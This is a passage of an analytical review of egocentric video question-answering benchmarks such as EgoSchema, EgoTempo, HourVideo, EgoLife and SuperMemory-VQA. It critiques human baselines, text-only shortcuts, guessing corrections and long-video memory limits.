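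*Video Active Perception* (2026), which presents a method for selecting informative frames, reports a small experiment consistent with this. The method starts from evenly spaced frames, and shifting these earlier or later by a third of the gap between them hardly changed scores on EgoSchema. This is only weak support, since the method then chooses further frames itself. The next section, on EgoTempo, covers text-only and single-frame scores, which are a more direct test.

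### People and models in 2023

Mangalam and colleagues had ten other Quantigo employees take the test under five conditions. The result without constraints comes from 9 hours of video, or roughly 180 questions, and the others come from about 5 hours each, or roughly 100 questions. The standard errors in the table are based on these question counts.

| Condition | Accuracy | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
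| Under one minute per question | 67.0% | 4.7 points |
| Under three minutes per question | 68.0% | 4.7 points |
| One frame per second, no time limit | 67.2% | 4.7 points |
| No constraints | 75.0% | 3.2 points |
| Watch first, then read the question | 76.2% | 4.3 points |

Later papers usually cite the last figure, 76.2%, as human performance, and people have compared models against it for three years. Its standard error is √(0.762 × 0.238/100), or 4.3 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval from about 68% to 85%. This calculation assumes 100 questions, but the actual number must have been different, because a score on 100 questions would be a whole percentage.

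The one-minute result is the most informative because people had to watch the video and do the reading within that minute. They scored 67%. The median certificate is about 100 seconds, so more than half the questions have certificates longer than a minute. If people had only guessed on those questions and matched their unconstrained accuracy on the rest, they would have scored at most 47.5%. Even a perfect score on the rest would have brought them to at most 60%. They may have skipped through the clips or sped them up, but they often found the right option without watching the whole certificate at normal speed.

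In the last condition, people could not return to the video once they had started reading the question. This resembles the strict memory test that Bärmann and Waibel proposed for QaEgo4D, but here the restriction did not lower scores. Mangalam and colleagues suggest that watching without the text may even help people concentrate, but a difference of 1.2 points is well within the noise. A simpler explanation is that the questions concern the gist of a clip, which people remember without trying. Not knowing the question in advance would probably hurt much more if it were about a detail, such as where someone left a screwdriver.

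People missed a quarter of the questions even with unlimited time, which is harder to explain. Every question had passed two rounds of checking by colleagues at the same company. Some test takers may have been careless, and some questions may have two defensible answers. Mangalam and colleagues acknowledge that a few mislabeled or badly formed questions probably remain. If ambiguity explains many of these errors, a score of 100% is neither possible nor meaningful.

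The models of the time did far worse. InternVideo was the best, scoring 32.1% with 90 frames, or about 15% after correcting for guessing. FrozenBiLM reached 26.9%, and VIOLET scored at chance. More frames did not reliably help. For example, mPLUG-Owl scored 27.0% with one frame, 31.1% with five and 20.0% with thirty, probably because it was trained on single images.

The multiple-choice format caused part of the problem. Given all five options at once, mPLUG-Owl usually chose the first, so the team asked it about each option separately and took the most confident "yes". InternVideo's multiple-choice mode had no place for a question, so the team had to combine the question with each option. The scores show that video models in early 2023 could barely take such a test, but they are little help in judging how much of the difficulty came from the length of the videos.

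### Scores since 2024

General multimodal models closed most of the gap in a little over a year. The table lists scores that laboratories reported as test results, meaning results on the full set of questions.

| Report | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Mangalam and colleagues, 2023 | InternVideo | 32.1% |
| *Qwen2-VL*, 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 63.2% |
| | GPT-4o | 72.2% |
| | Qwen2-VL-72B | 77.9% |
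| *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report*, 2025 | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 68.6% |
| *Molmo2*, 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro | 68.9% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.1% |
| | GPT-5 | 75.6% |

The largest model in *Qwen2-VL* (2024), a report from the Chinese company Alibaba, was the first to score above the human figure. Its lead of 1.7 points is much smaller than the uncertainty in the human score, so the result is best read as a tie. The model's score has a standard error of only 0.6 points on about 5,000 questions. GPT-4o's 72.2% was already inside the 95% interval for the human score. Even Alibaba's smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, scored 54.9%, compared with 32.1% for the best model that Mangalam and colleagues had tested.

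After 2024 the scores in these reports stopped rising. Alibaba's *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (2025) gives 65.0% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, slightly below the 66.7% of its same-size predecessor. *Molmo2* (January 2026), from the Allen Institute for AI, compares GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and other models, none of which reaches 76%. Its tables combine developers' published scores with the institute's own measurements, and the report warns that prompts and numbers of frames may differ. A gap of two or three points between models from different laboratories may therefore not show that one is better.

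*Molmo2* compares six proprietary models on EgoSchema and LVBench, another benchmark of long videos. On EgoSchema, Gemini 3 Pro is last with 68.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 is second with 73.1%. On LVBench, Gemini 3 Pro is first with 77.0% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 is last with 50.5%. Differences in settings are unlikely to explain a reversal of that size. Scores on EgoSchema apparently depend on something other than the ability to work through a long recording, perhaps skill at choosing between abstract summaries or knowledge of which summary the question writer would prefer.

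The plateau in the seventies has at least two plausible explanations. The remaining questions may be truly hard, or many of them may have a debatable answer key, in which case better models would keep disagreeing with it, as people did. The human results and the rule about "less correct" options make the second explanation quite likely, but only a review of the questions that strong models miss could settle it.

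Training data could also have raised some scores. Mangalam and colleagues intended EgoSchema for models that had not trained on it. But its clips come from Ego4D, and its questions and answers were written from Ego4D's narrations, which are available to researchers. A model that trained on those narrations would already have seen that source text.

### The public subset and current use

Many published EgoSchema scores cover only a tenth of the benchmark. *EgoSchema Dataset Download Repository*, by Mangalam, Akshulakov and Malik, provides all 5,031 questions and their videos, but the answers to only 500 questions. To get a score for the full set, researchers have to submit their model's choices to the competition site Kaggle or to the team's own server. Hiding the other answers makes it harder to train on them or tune a method to them.

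Papers differ in how they use the public subset. *Temporal Chain of Thought* (2025) used the 500 questions to compare versions of its method, then reported a result on the full set. *VideoARM* (2025) tested only on 500 questions and called them representative. The public subset seems to be easier, judging by scores on leaderboard sites. Papers With Code 2's *Question Answering on EgoSchema (subset)* lists the model Tarsier at 68.6%, while HyperAI's *Zero Shot Video Question Answer On Egoschema 1* lists it at 61.7%, apparently for the full set. Wizwand's *Egocentric Video Understanding on EgoSchema subset total* lists the method EchoPrune at 62.2% on the subset and 58.7% on the full set. The standard error on 500 questions is about 2 points, so chance could explain EchoPrune's 3.5-point gap but probably not Tarsier's 6.9-point gap. These are only two methods, and leaderboard sites make mistakes,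 but a subset score should not be treated as equivalent to the same score on the full set.

The small size of the subset also matters for claims of progress. *Video Finetuning Improves Reasoning Between Frames* (2025) had models add descriptions of what happens between frames, and reports gains of 1.6 to 7.4 points on the 500 questions. The largest gain is substantial, but the smallest amounts to eight questions. The paper also describes a prompt that asks for a letter from A to D, although EgoSchema has five options. If the models were given that prompt, they had no valid way to choose the fifth option.

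Public answers let others study results question by question. AIMS's *EgoSchema (released LLoVi configurations)*, an entry in a Stanford database, covers eleven configurations of LLoVi, a method that gives a language model captions of the video instead of the frames. EgoSchema suits such methods unusually well because the language models that wrote its questions also worked from similar text descriptions of the video.

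Researchers still use EgoSchema in 2026, though mostly alongside many other benchmarks. *Molmo2* includes it in a table with a dozen other video tests. In June 2026, the site LLM Stats listed only nine models for EgoSchema, and the top open model was still Qwen2-VL-72B from 2024. This suggests that few large developers now report a score, although such sites miss many results.

*EgoTools* (September 2026) compared EgoSchema with a new test that asks questions about how people use tools, with eight options per question. One model scored 69.0% on EgoSchema and 50.0% on the new test, where human experts scored 83.2%. After correction for guessing, the model is about 9 points behind people on EgoSchema and 38 points behind on the new test. A model can therefore be nearly as good as people at summarizing what someone is doing but much worse at recognizing how they are doing it.

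## EgoTempo: how much of the video the questions need

EgoSchema's temporal certificates measure how much video a person needs to confirm an answer. The simplest way to measure how much a model needs is to remove the video and see how far its score falls. In 2025, Plizzari and colleagues at Google gave the company's 2024 model Gemini 1.5 Flash questions from several first-person benchmarks with no video, with one frame and with many frames. They also built a new benchmark, EgoTempo, whose questions are meant to depend on the whole clip.

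### Taking the video away

The single frame came from the middle of each clip. The table shows the percentage of questions that Gemini 1.5 Flash answered correctly.

| Benchmark | Format | Text only | One frame | One frame per 10 s | One per 2 s | One per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EgoTaskQA | Open-ended | 57.8 | 40.6 | 41.3 | 55.7 | 54.9 |
| EgoSchema | Five options | 31.3 | 50.6 | 69.8 | 70.4 | 70.5 |
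| EgoTempo | Open-ended | 10.0 | 9.1 | 19.0 | 32.7 | 39.1 |

The model scored 69.8% on EgoSchema with 18 frames per clip, or one every ten seconds. Adding another 162 frames raised the score by less than a point. So although the evidence for an answer typically lasts 100 seconds, a sparse sample of frames is enough.

A single frame from the middle of an EgoSchema clip is part of the video, and it often shows both the place and the activity. Plizzari and colleagues are therefore wrong to conclude from the single-frame scores that a model can answer half of EgoSchema's questions without looking at the video, a claim they also make about EgoTaskQA. The EgoSchema score also includes lucky guesses. With five options, correcting for guessing gives (0.506 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2) = 0.38, so the model could answer about 38% of the questions from one frame without guessing. The corrected figure is about 14%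 from the text alone and 63% from a frame every second, so one frame gave the model about three-fifths of what it could get from the full clip. That is a serious weakness in a test of long video, but the model still needed to see some of the video for most of the questions it could answer without guessing.

The conclusion is too mild for EgoTaskQA, a benchmark about people doing household tasks, because Gemini 1.5 Flash scored higher with no video (57.8%) than with one frame per second (54.9%). The model could answer many of the questions using common sense. For example, when asked about the state of some juice before a person drinks it, it replied that the juice was in the cup. A single frame could also mislead the model. When asked whether opening something had changed the fridge, it tended to answer "no" if the frame showed no fridge, but the right answer was "yes". Although the questions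 are open-ended, a model can easily guess the answer when it is "yes" or "no".

Text-only scores also depend on which model is tested. In *MoReVQA*, Min, Buch and colleagues (2024) gave the language model PaLM 2 all 5,000 EgoSchema questions without video. It scored 41.0%, or 26% after correction for guessing. This beat every video model that Mangalam and colleagues had tested a year earlier, even though they had applied a text-only filter to the questions. The full MoReVQA system, in which PaLM 2 also received descriptions of frames and of the moments most relevant to the question, scored 51.7%, or 40% after correction. PaLM 2 therefore achieved about two-thirds of the full system's corrected score from the text alone. Min and colleagues suspect that the language models that wrote the questions left clues in them.

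PaLM 2's text-only score is almost ten points above Gemini's. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, even though Gemini answered only the 500 public questions. A text-only score is best read as a lower estimate of how much a benchmark gives away, because another model may use clues that this one didn't. The score also shows only that a model can guess an answer without the video, and the same model may still work the answer out from the video when it has one.

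### How the EgoTempo questions came about

EgoTempo's clips come from Ego4D and last 3 to 140 seconds, with an average of 45. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger model from the same family as the tested one, used each clip and its narrations to write a fuller description that included the background narrators leave out. It then wrote questions and answers from the description and the clip.

People compared the results with the clips. They kept a question if it needed information from several frames and the question and answer made sense together. They also dropped every question that Gemini could answer from a single frame. This left 500 questions on 365 clips, with 50 questions in each of ten categories. Five categories concern actions, with questions such as "How many times does the person open the fridge?" The other five concern objects, for instance where the kettle is at the start and end of the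 clip.

The answers are open-ended and average ten words. Gemini 1.5 Pro is also the judge model. To estimate the chance level, Plizzari and colleagues paired each question with a random answer from the same category, and that answer was right 4.9% of the time. The figure was 23.5% for counting objects, because small numbers recur often.

Gemini's low single-frame score is partly a result of the filter, so models that weren't used for filtering are better evidence. From one frame, GPT-4o scored 12.9% and Alibaba's Qwen2-VL-72B scored 15.7%. Those scores are above chance but low, so the questions are hard to answer from a single image. However, Qwen2-VL-72B scored only 28.4% with 32 frames, less than double its single-frame score.

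EgoTempo's questions require more of the video than EgoSchema's, but not all of it. On EgoTempo, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 24.3% with four frames, 34.9% with 16 and 38.9% with 64. Sixteen frames, or roughly one every three seconds, were enough for nine-tenths of its best score. On EgoSchema, it reached 99% of its best score with 18 frames. GPT-4o gained more from extra frames on EgoTempo and reached 44.4% with 64, the highest score in the EgoTempo paper. Zamani and Ziaeetabar's survey therefore goes too far in describing EgoTempo's questions as unanswerable without integrating the whole video.

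### Why 4.3 and 1.4 are hard to compare

Plizzari and colleagues summarize their audit by dividing the score at one frame per second by the score with a single frame. The ratio is 1.4 for EgoSchema and 4.3 for EgoTempo, so EgoTempo seems to depend on video about three times as much.

The answer format distorts this comparison. Random guessing scores 20% on EgoSchema, so even a perfect model could only reach five times that, and a model starting from 50.6% could not quite double its score. On an open-ended test, the starting score can be close to zero, where a small change greatly affects the ratio. The 95% interval for Gemini's 9.1% runs from about 6.6% to 11.6%, which alone allows ratios between 3.4 and 5.9. The 9.1% is also inconsistent with the paper's single-frame scores for the ten categories, which average 7.8% and would make the ratio 5.0.

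The paper's appendix allows a much better comparison, because the team also ran the EgoTempo questions as multiple choice. They used Gemini 1.5 Pro to write three wrong options for each question, then tested Gemini 1.5 Flash again. The table shows the results in percent, alongside those for EgoSchema.

| Test | Text only | One frame | One frame per second | Ratio of video to one frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
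| EgoTempo, open-ended | 10.0 | 9.1 | 39.1 | 4.3 |
| EgoTempo, four options | 36.2 | 43.8 | 60.9 | 1.4 |
| EgoSchema, five options | 31.3 | 50.6 | 70.5 | 1.4 |
| EgoTempo, four options, corrected for guessing | 15 | 25 | 48 | 1.9 |
| EgoSchema, corrected for guessing | 14 | 38 | 63 | 1.7 |

When its questions are multiple choice, EgoTempo has the same ratio as EgoSchema. After correction for guessing, the text-only scores are nearly equal, and going from one frame to the full video adds 23 points for EgoTempo and 25 for EgoSchema. Most of the difference between the ratios of 4.3 and 1.4 therefore comes from the question format. The questions themselves still differ, since a single frame helps less in answering EgoTempo's.

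The same results are a good argument for open-ended questions. When Gemini 1.5 Flash was given one frame and asked for a sequence of actions, it was right 2% of the time when it answered in its own words and 59% of the time when it chose from a list of options. The options let it recognize a plausible list of steps that it could not have produced itself.

Even so, *Incentivizing Temporal-Awareness in Egocentric Video Understanding Models* (2026) turns EgoTempo into a multiple-choice test to make scoring more stable. Gemini 2.5 wrote the wrong answers after being given the video and told to choose ones that fit the scene and are close in time to the right answer. This should make them harder to rule out than options written from the text alone, but differences in wording between the human-checked right answers and the machine-written wrong ones could still help a model guess.

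### Shuffled frames

A model may need many frames because the answer depends on their order, or only because the relevant object appears in a few of them. To distinguish these cases, Plizzari and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same frames, one per second, in scrambled order. The table shows its scores in percent and those of 20 people who watched the clips.

| Category | Text only | Frames in order | Frames shuffled | People |
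|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence of actions | 0 | 36 | 12 | 25 |
| What happened before or after | 18 | 42 | 14 | 57 |
| Sequence of objects | 4 | 24 | 4 | 45 |
| Likely next action | 4 | 46 | 32 | 54 |
| Counting actions | 20 | 12 | 36 | 78 |
| Counting objects | 26 | 40 | 38 | 76 |
| Action done to an object | 8 | 47 | 45 | 60 |
| Spatial relations | 16 | 64 | 70 | 69 |
| Locating objects | 2 | 38 | 32 | 65 |
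| Object used in an action | 2 | 42 | 40 | 65 |
| All | 10.0 | 39.1 | 32.3 | 63.2 |

The overall drop of seven points came entirely from the three categories directly about the order of events (the two kinds of sequence, and what happened before or after), where the average fell from 34% to 10%. In the other seven, it barely changed, from 41.3% to 41.8%. For this model, most of EgoTempo tests whether it can find something in a clip, and about a third tests whether it follows the order of events.

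Scrambling the frames might hurt a stronger model's performance more in those seven categories. Some of their questions involve order, such as where a towel was at the beginning, and a model that uses order poorly loses little when the frames are scrambled.

The strangest results are for counting actions, where Gemini scored 20% without the video, 12% with it and 36% with the frames shuffled. Across the 50 questions, shuffling raised the number of right answers from 6 to 18. This is unlikely to be luck, because shuffling also raised the score from 14% to 32% when the model saw one frame every two seconds. Plizzari and colleagues observe that extra frames can cause counting errors when a repeated action appears in several of them. Perhaps the model mistakes one slow opening of a fridge for several when the frames are in order, and guesses a typical small number when they are not. The paper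 does not test this, but the higher scores on shuffled video suggest that the model was not really counting.

Smaller differences in the table mean little. A score of 42% on 50 questions has a 95% interval from about 28% to 56%. The fall from 42% to 14% is too large to dismiss, but the rise from 64% to 70% for spatial relations is a difference of three questions.

### People, the judge and newer models

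The human score of 63.2% has become the standard comparison for EgoTempo, but it doesn't fit the human scores by category. Those average only 59.5% across the ten categories, and the overall score should be close to that because the categories are the same size.

People did worst on sequences of actions, scoring 25% to Gemini's 36%. Plizzari and colleagues attribute this to differences in how finely people divide an activity into steps. For example, the reference answer might say that someone opens a can, adds the sauce, takes the can to the sink, rinses it and puts it on the counter. A person who writes "adds the sauce and washes the can" has understood the clip but may be marked wrong. Gemini generated the first drafts of the reference answers, so another multimodal model may match their level of detail more closely than a person does. This doesn't necessarily favor Gemini over other models,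 as GPT-4o scored about 40% in the same category.

The judge model is also slightly too strict. Plizzari and colleagues checked 100 answers and disagreed with the judge on four, all of which it had rejected and they would accept. In one case the reference answer was "bouillon powder" and the tested model had described "a small, orange-lidded container". Such errors lower scores by a few points.

Models have since passed the human figure. ByteDance's *Seed2.0*, a 2026 release page, lists these scores on EgoTempo:

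| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Seed2.0 Pro | 71.8% |
| Seed2.0 Mini | 67.2% |
| Seed1.8 | 67% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 65.4% |
| People | 63.2% |
| Seed2.0 Lite | 61.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 58.4% |

The best score has risen by 27 points since GPT-4o's 44.4%. Seed2.0 Pro's lead over people is almost three standard errors, so it is probably real, while Gemini 3 Pro's lead could easily be due to chance. The 2025 paper concluded that models fall far short of people on these questions, which is no longer true of the total score. It may still be true of some categories, such as counting, where people got more than three-quarters of the questions right and the answers leave little room for interpretation, but ByteDance gives no scores by category.

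In *EgoCaptioner* (Tang, Shi and colleagues, November 2026), each model described EgoTempo clips in writing, and Gemini 3.8 Flash then answered the questions from the descriptions alone. It got 52.6% right with GPT-6 Astra's descriptions, 41.2% with its own and 23.6% with Gemini 3.1 Pro's. These scores are not comparable with the ones above, because a description can leave out the detail needed to answer a question. The setup is closer to Bärmann and Waibel's strict memory test, because the model writes the description without seeing the question. A low score may simply mean that the description was short. Still, Gemini 3.8 Flash got more answers right from GPT-6 Astra's descriptions than Gemini 1.5 Flash got from the video itself in 2024.

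### Removing questions that models can guess

Benchmark builders can instead keep multiple choice and remove the guessable questions. *MM-Ego* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tried this with EgoMemoria, a benchmark of 7,026 four-option questions about 629 Ego4D videos that last from 30 seconds to an hour. Language models wrote the questions from narrations, and ChatGPT added the wrong options.

Even in the paper's own samples, such options can give away the answer. For "Did I use a ladder during the process?", three options begin with "No" and one with "Yes". For a question about the color of a car, three of the four options still have list numbers. ChatGPT presumably supplied those three, which would make the option without a number the right one.

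The first scores were higher than Ye and colleagues had expected, so they tested three models without video: LLaVA-OneVision, a version of it with extra training on first-person questions, and their own model, MM-Ego. They removed the questions that one model had answered correctly without video, tested all three models on the rest, repeated this for each of the other two models, and averaged the results.

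| Questions removed | LLaVA-OneVision | MM-Ego |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.5% | 79.6% |
| Those that LLaVA-OneVision guessed | 50.3% | 70.3% |
| Those that its retrained version guessed | 50.1% | 66.0% |
| Those that MM-Ego guessed | 41.6% | 47.6% |
| Average of the three filters | 47.3% | 61.3% |

MM-Ego's fall from 79.6% to 47.6% makes it possible to work out how much it must have guessed. Let r be the share of questions that it answered correctly without video. Even if it got every one of those right again with the video, its total score would be

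79.6 = 100r + 47.6(1 − r),

which gives r = 0.61. If it got some of them wrong, r would have to be larger. MM-Ego therefore answered at least about 60% of the questions without seeing anything, on a test where chance is 25%. The same calculation for LLaVA-OneVision gives a minimum of 30%. MM-Ego had trained on 7 million questions that came from Ego4D narrations by the same method, and it had probably learned what kind of answer that method tends to produce.

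The filter also biases scores against the model whose guesses it uses. A model that ignored the video would give the same answers with and without it, so on the questions it had failed to guess, it would score zero rather than the 25% expected by chance. Averaging over three models reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. The filtered scores can rank the three models, but they no longer have a meaningful chance level.

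Filters of this kind also become less effective over time. Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Watch Before You Answer*, gave recent models the questions from three video benchmarks without the videos. None of the three is first-person, but all are multiple-choice, like EgoSchema. One of them, VideoMME, had been filtered to remove questions that a leading model of the time could answer from text.

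| Model, without video | VideoMME | VideoMMMU | MMVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance level | 25.0% | 9.8% | 19.8% |
| GPT-4o | 47.0% | 38.6% | 46.6% |
| GPT-5 | 48.2% | 41.0% | 57.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.2% | 61.1% | 63.4% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that text alone is enough for 40% to 60% of the questions, but this includes lucky guesses. After correcting for guessing, the range is 29% to 33% for GPT-4o and 44% to 57% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the claim is too high for the older model and about right for the newer one. The trend is more worrying than the level because part of the improvement that newer models show on these benchmarks would have appeared without the videos.

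The paper sorts the shortcuts into four kinds. Sometimes the wording gives the answer away, as when a question asks how a cookie changes after someone decorates it and one option is that it becomes more colorful. General knowledge can also be enough, for example that people descending cliffs usually rely on a rope. A model can also rule out absurd options, such as pouring cooking oil onto the floor, or correctly guess a typical scene, such as a cat grooming itself.

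Guessable questions also do harm in training, evidently because a model can learn from them to rely on the text. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on 263,000 questions about images and videos. Its average on the three benchmarks, with 64 frames per video, fell from 57.2% to 53.3%. When they used only the 182,000 questions that GPT-5-mini could not answer from text, the average rose to 59.5% instead.

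Ego-EXTRA instead starts from questions people asked while looking at something. An expert in another room watched a trainee's live video and gave advice through earbuds as the trainee repaired a bicycle, baked, cooked or assembled something. The trainees asked things like "Does this go here?", which mean little to anyone who can't see the scene. The language model Llama 3.1 405B turned the transcripts into questions with one right and four wrong answers. Human checkers discarded about 25% of these as irrelevant or badly formed. In a later round they also watched the clips and removed 28% for not depending properly on the video, which left more than 15,000 questions.

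People did the filtering, so the low text-only scores are not a by-product of it. *Ego-EXTRA* reports that five language models scored between 8.7% and 26.7% without video, where chance is 20%. The lowest score is so far below chance that the model probably often failed to name a valid option. After correction for guessing, the best score is about 8%, compared with 26% for PaLM 2 on EgoSchema. The human checks evidently worked, at least against the language models of 2024 and early 2025.

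The best video model, LLaVA-OneVision, scored 33.1% with eight frames from the five seconds before the question and 25.3% with a single frame from the moment of the question. People scored 89.7% on a sample of 217 questions. Some of this gap probably comes from missing trade knowledge, since a model may detect a flat tire but lack the knowledge to deal with one that won't inflate. The questions require very little memory. When the researchers spread the eight frames over the last 30 seconds instead of the last five, LLaVA-OneVision's score fell to 29.8%, most likely because the most recent frames were the ones that mattered.

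## HourVideo, EgoLife and CapMem: memory over hours and days

Clips in EgoSchema and EgoTempo last at most three minutes, so a model can receive a frame for every second. A recording of an hour or a week is usually too large for that, so someone has to choose which parts to give the model and in what form, often before anyone has asked a question.

### When a recording no longer fits

A multimodal model converts each frame into tokens, the small units in which it also processes text, and it accepts only a limited number of them at once. Liang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *CapMem*, count 1,024 tokens per frame. At that rate, one hour of video at one frame per second comes to

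3,600 × 1,024 = 3,686,400 tokens.

Many current models accept about a million tokens, and some video encodings are just compact enough to fit an hour within that limit. *SuperMemory-VQA* (Alam, Siam and colleagues, 2026) gives a rate of 263 tokens per second of video for Google's Gemini models, so an hour takes 946,800 tokens. At that rate, one person's week of recordings in EgoLife, about 44 hours, would take 42 million tokens, far over the limit.

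The simplest remedy is to drop frames. In the CapMem tests, most models received at most 768 frames per video, and the InternVL models received 128. Over an hour of video, that is one frame every 4.7 seconds for most models and one every 28 seconds for InternVL. The chance that a frame catches the two seconds in which C puts the knife behind the kettle is then 43% for most models and 7% for InternVL.

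A model can also compress the video by merging similar tokens, which keeps more of the timeline but loses some detail. A third option is for a model to write a caption for each short stretch of video and later answer questions from the captions. Judging by the token counts in *CapMem*, the captions for a typical video take only about 10,000 tokens. Finally, a retrieval system can search for the frames or captions that match the question and give the model only those. This makes it possible to search a week of video, but a search of captions can't find a detail that no caption mentions.

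### HourVideo: one hour at a time

Chandrasegaran and colleagues built HourVideo in 2024 to test models on recordings of this length. It has 12,976 five-option questions on 500 Ego4D videos, each 20 to 120 minutes long. The questions fall into four groups and 18 types. The table shows two systems' scores, in percent, on some of these types. In the first system, GPT-4 described each minute of video and then answered from its descriptions. In the second, Gemini 1.5 Pro received the video itself, at one frame every two seconds.

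| Group | Example of a question | GPT-4, captions | Gemini 1.5 Pro, video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization | In what order did the wearer do things to prepare the dessert? | 41.5 | 59.5 |
| Perception | Which dairy products did the wearer pick up? | 33.1 | 41.8 |
| | How long after starting the pizza did the wearer throw away the box? | 20.2 | 19.7 |
| Visual reasoning | Why did the wearer leave the garage a second time? | 24.7 | 41.0 |
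| | Which picture shows the layout of the apartment? | 37.8 | 21.4 |
| Navigation | How did the wearer get from the entrance to the apartment? | 20.0 | 19.2 |
| All 18 types | | 25.7 | 37.3 |

After correction for guessing, the overall scores are about 7% and 22%. Both systems did best at summarization, where a rough account of the hour helps a lot. They scored at chance on questions about routes and about the time between two events. The caption system's lead on layouts may be luck, since there were probably only about 45 such questions, judging from the percentages.

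Gemini and the caption-based system used different models, so Gemini's overall lead of 11.6 points doesn't show that video is better than captions. GPT-4 scored 19.6% without video, which is chance level, but it was also one of the two models used to filter the questions.

Three human experts answered 213 questions about 14 of the videos and got 85.0% right, with a 95% interval from about 80% to 90%. The gap of almost 48 points is far too large to be due to chance, but it only compares people with the models of 2024.

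Chandrasegaran's team spent $2,621, or $4.60 per question, putting 570 questions to Gemini one at a time. Asking all questions of one type about a video together cut the cost by two-thirds, and Gemini scored 38.9%, compared with 36.8% when asked one at a time. The main results come from this cheaper procedure, so they may slightly overstate the model's accuracy for a user who asks a single question.

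### EgoLife: a week in one house

*EgoLife* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extended the recording to seven days, during which six volunteers lived together, wore camera glasses for about eight hours a day and prepared an Earth Day party. Fifteen fixed cameras filmed the shared rooms. After cleaning the data, the team had 266 hours of first-person video, or 44.3 hours per person.

EgoLife's footage overrepresents activity, as Ego4D's does. If a volunteer lay around watching TikTok for long, the researchers gently suggested doing something more meaningful. Every three hours, they also collected the glasses for about an hour to copy the data and asked the volunteers to rest in their rooms, so this rest went unrecorded. The footage also covers the habits of only six people in one unusual week.

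The benchmark built on this footage, EgoLifeQA, has 500 multiple-choice questions per person, of five types:

- *EntityLog* covers details of objects, such as their price or where someone last used them.
- *EventRecall* covers past events, including the last time the wearer did some important task.
- *HabitInsight* covers patterns of behavior, such as what the wearer usually uses to control a computer.
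- *RelationMap* covers dealings between people, so a model has to recognize who is who.
- *TaskMaster* covers what to do next in light of earlier events, such as buying a pen when the ink is low.

GPT-4o proposed about 100,000 questions per person. Annotators used these mainly as suggestions, chose and revised 500 per person, and wrote the incorrect answer options. Every question needs information that is at least five minutes old, and 2,003 of the 3,000 need information from more than two hours earlier.

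Yang and colleagues call this distance the certificate length. EgoSchema uses the same term for how much video a person needs to confirm an answer, which this distance does not measure. A two-second view of some scissors three days ago would have a certificate length of three days. Even a question about a habit may need little video. Alam and colleagues point out that a single view of the wearer using a touchpad supports the answer to the question about the computer.

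Yang's team built EgoButler to search the week of video. It writes a caption for every 30 seconds of video and audio, then summarizes the captions by hour and by day. To answer a question, it chooses a likely day, then an hour, then three clips. In the first tests, on one person's 500 questions, it scored 36.9% with captions from Gemini 1.5 Pro, 36.2% with captions from GPT-4o and 36.0% with captions from the team's own model, EgoGPT. The differences between these scores could easily be due to chance. Random guessing would score 25%.

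EgoButler scored clearly higher, at 45.5%, with captions that people had checked, so the models' captions had evidently left out or garbled a good deal.

Retrieval helped with older events. Given only half an hour of video, EgoGPT scored 25.0% on questions about events more than a day old, which is chance level. With retrieval it scored 35.4%. For events less than two hours old, retrieval made no real difference (28.2% without it and 27.2% with it). *EgoSelf* (2026), which stores a graph of the wearer's interactions, also reports a higher score for events over a day old (38.8%) than for those under two hours old (31.3%). A system that searches an index can reach an old entry as easily as a recent one. Questions about older events may also concern habits more often, and habits leave evidence in many places.

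### SuperMemory-VQA: when the recording has no answer

A wearable assistant will often get questions about things the camera missed, so Alam and colleagues, at Ohio State University and Meta, gave every question in SuperMemory-VQA an option saying that the question cannot be answered. For an answerable question, the other three options are a correct answer, a vague one and a wrong one. For an unanswerable question, all three are wrong.

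Ten people recorded 52.9 hours with camera glasses, in a rented home and outdoors, while loosely following scripts such as a recipe or the rules of a board game. The 4,853 questions cover where objects are, what people said, what a scene looked like, the order of events, what the wearer meant to do, and how past facts affect the present (for example, whether the dryer will finish before the wearer's bus leaves). About a third of the questions need evidence from more than one moment. Three people recorded on several days, over up to two weeks, but most questions concern events only one or two hours earlier.

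Alam's team tested ten models with two retrieval systems, EgoButler and Video-RAG. Video-RAG searches transcripts, text visible in the video and lists of detected objects, then gives the model the matching text and 32 frames from the most relevant half hour. The table shows the percentage of correct choices for four of the models.

| Model | Video-RAG | EgoButler |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 61.0 | 54.1 |
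| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53.2 | 42.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.3 | 48.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 45.6 | 41.5 |

In a text-only test on one person's 1,017 questions, the small language model Qwen3-8B scored 23.8%, where chance is 25%. A larger model might guess more answers correctly. Gemini 3 Flash may have had an advantage in the main test, because it also wrote the captions that the questions were based on.

The total scores make these systems look more useful than they are. Gemini 3 Flash answered only 42.9% of the answerable questions correctly and wrongly chose "cannot be answered" for 39.9% of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so for 70.9%. Both models must have gained much of their total on unanswerable questions, where a system that always chose "cannot be answered" would be right every time. Even if Flash got every unanswerable question right, these questions would have to make up at least a fifth of the benchmark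 to raise its total from 42.9% to 54.1%, and almost a third to raise it to 61.0%.

Many refusals may have been reasonable given what the model received. With 32 frames for half an hour of video, the frames are about 56 seconds apart. A model that never receives a frame showing the small object in question can only refuse or guess, and the benchmark marks a refusal as wrong. In several examples where the question assumed something that had not happened, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused while Flash invented details. Someone who would rather have no answer than a false one might prefer Pro despite its lower score.

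### CapMem: captions against video

EgoButler and Video-RAG combine search with captions or frames, so their scores don't show what each part contributes. Liang and colleagues compared captions and video directly. CapMem has 1,000 four-option questions on 75 videos totaling 33.7 hours. Fifty-six of the videos come from Ego4D, and 792 of the questions concern videos longer than 20 minutes.

People wrote the questions from 50 templates, adding details of appearance, position and action to make the answer options hard to tell apart. The team then tested four models on the questions without the video and removed every question that at least three of them got right. Human checkers confirmed that a viewer could answer the remaining questions from the video.

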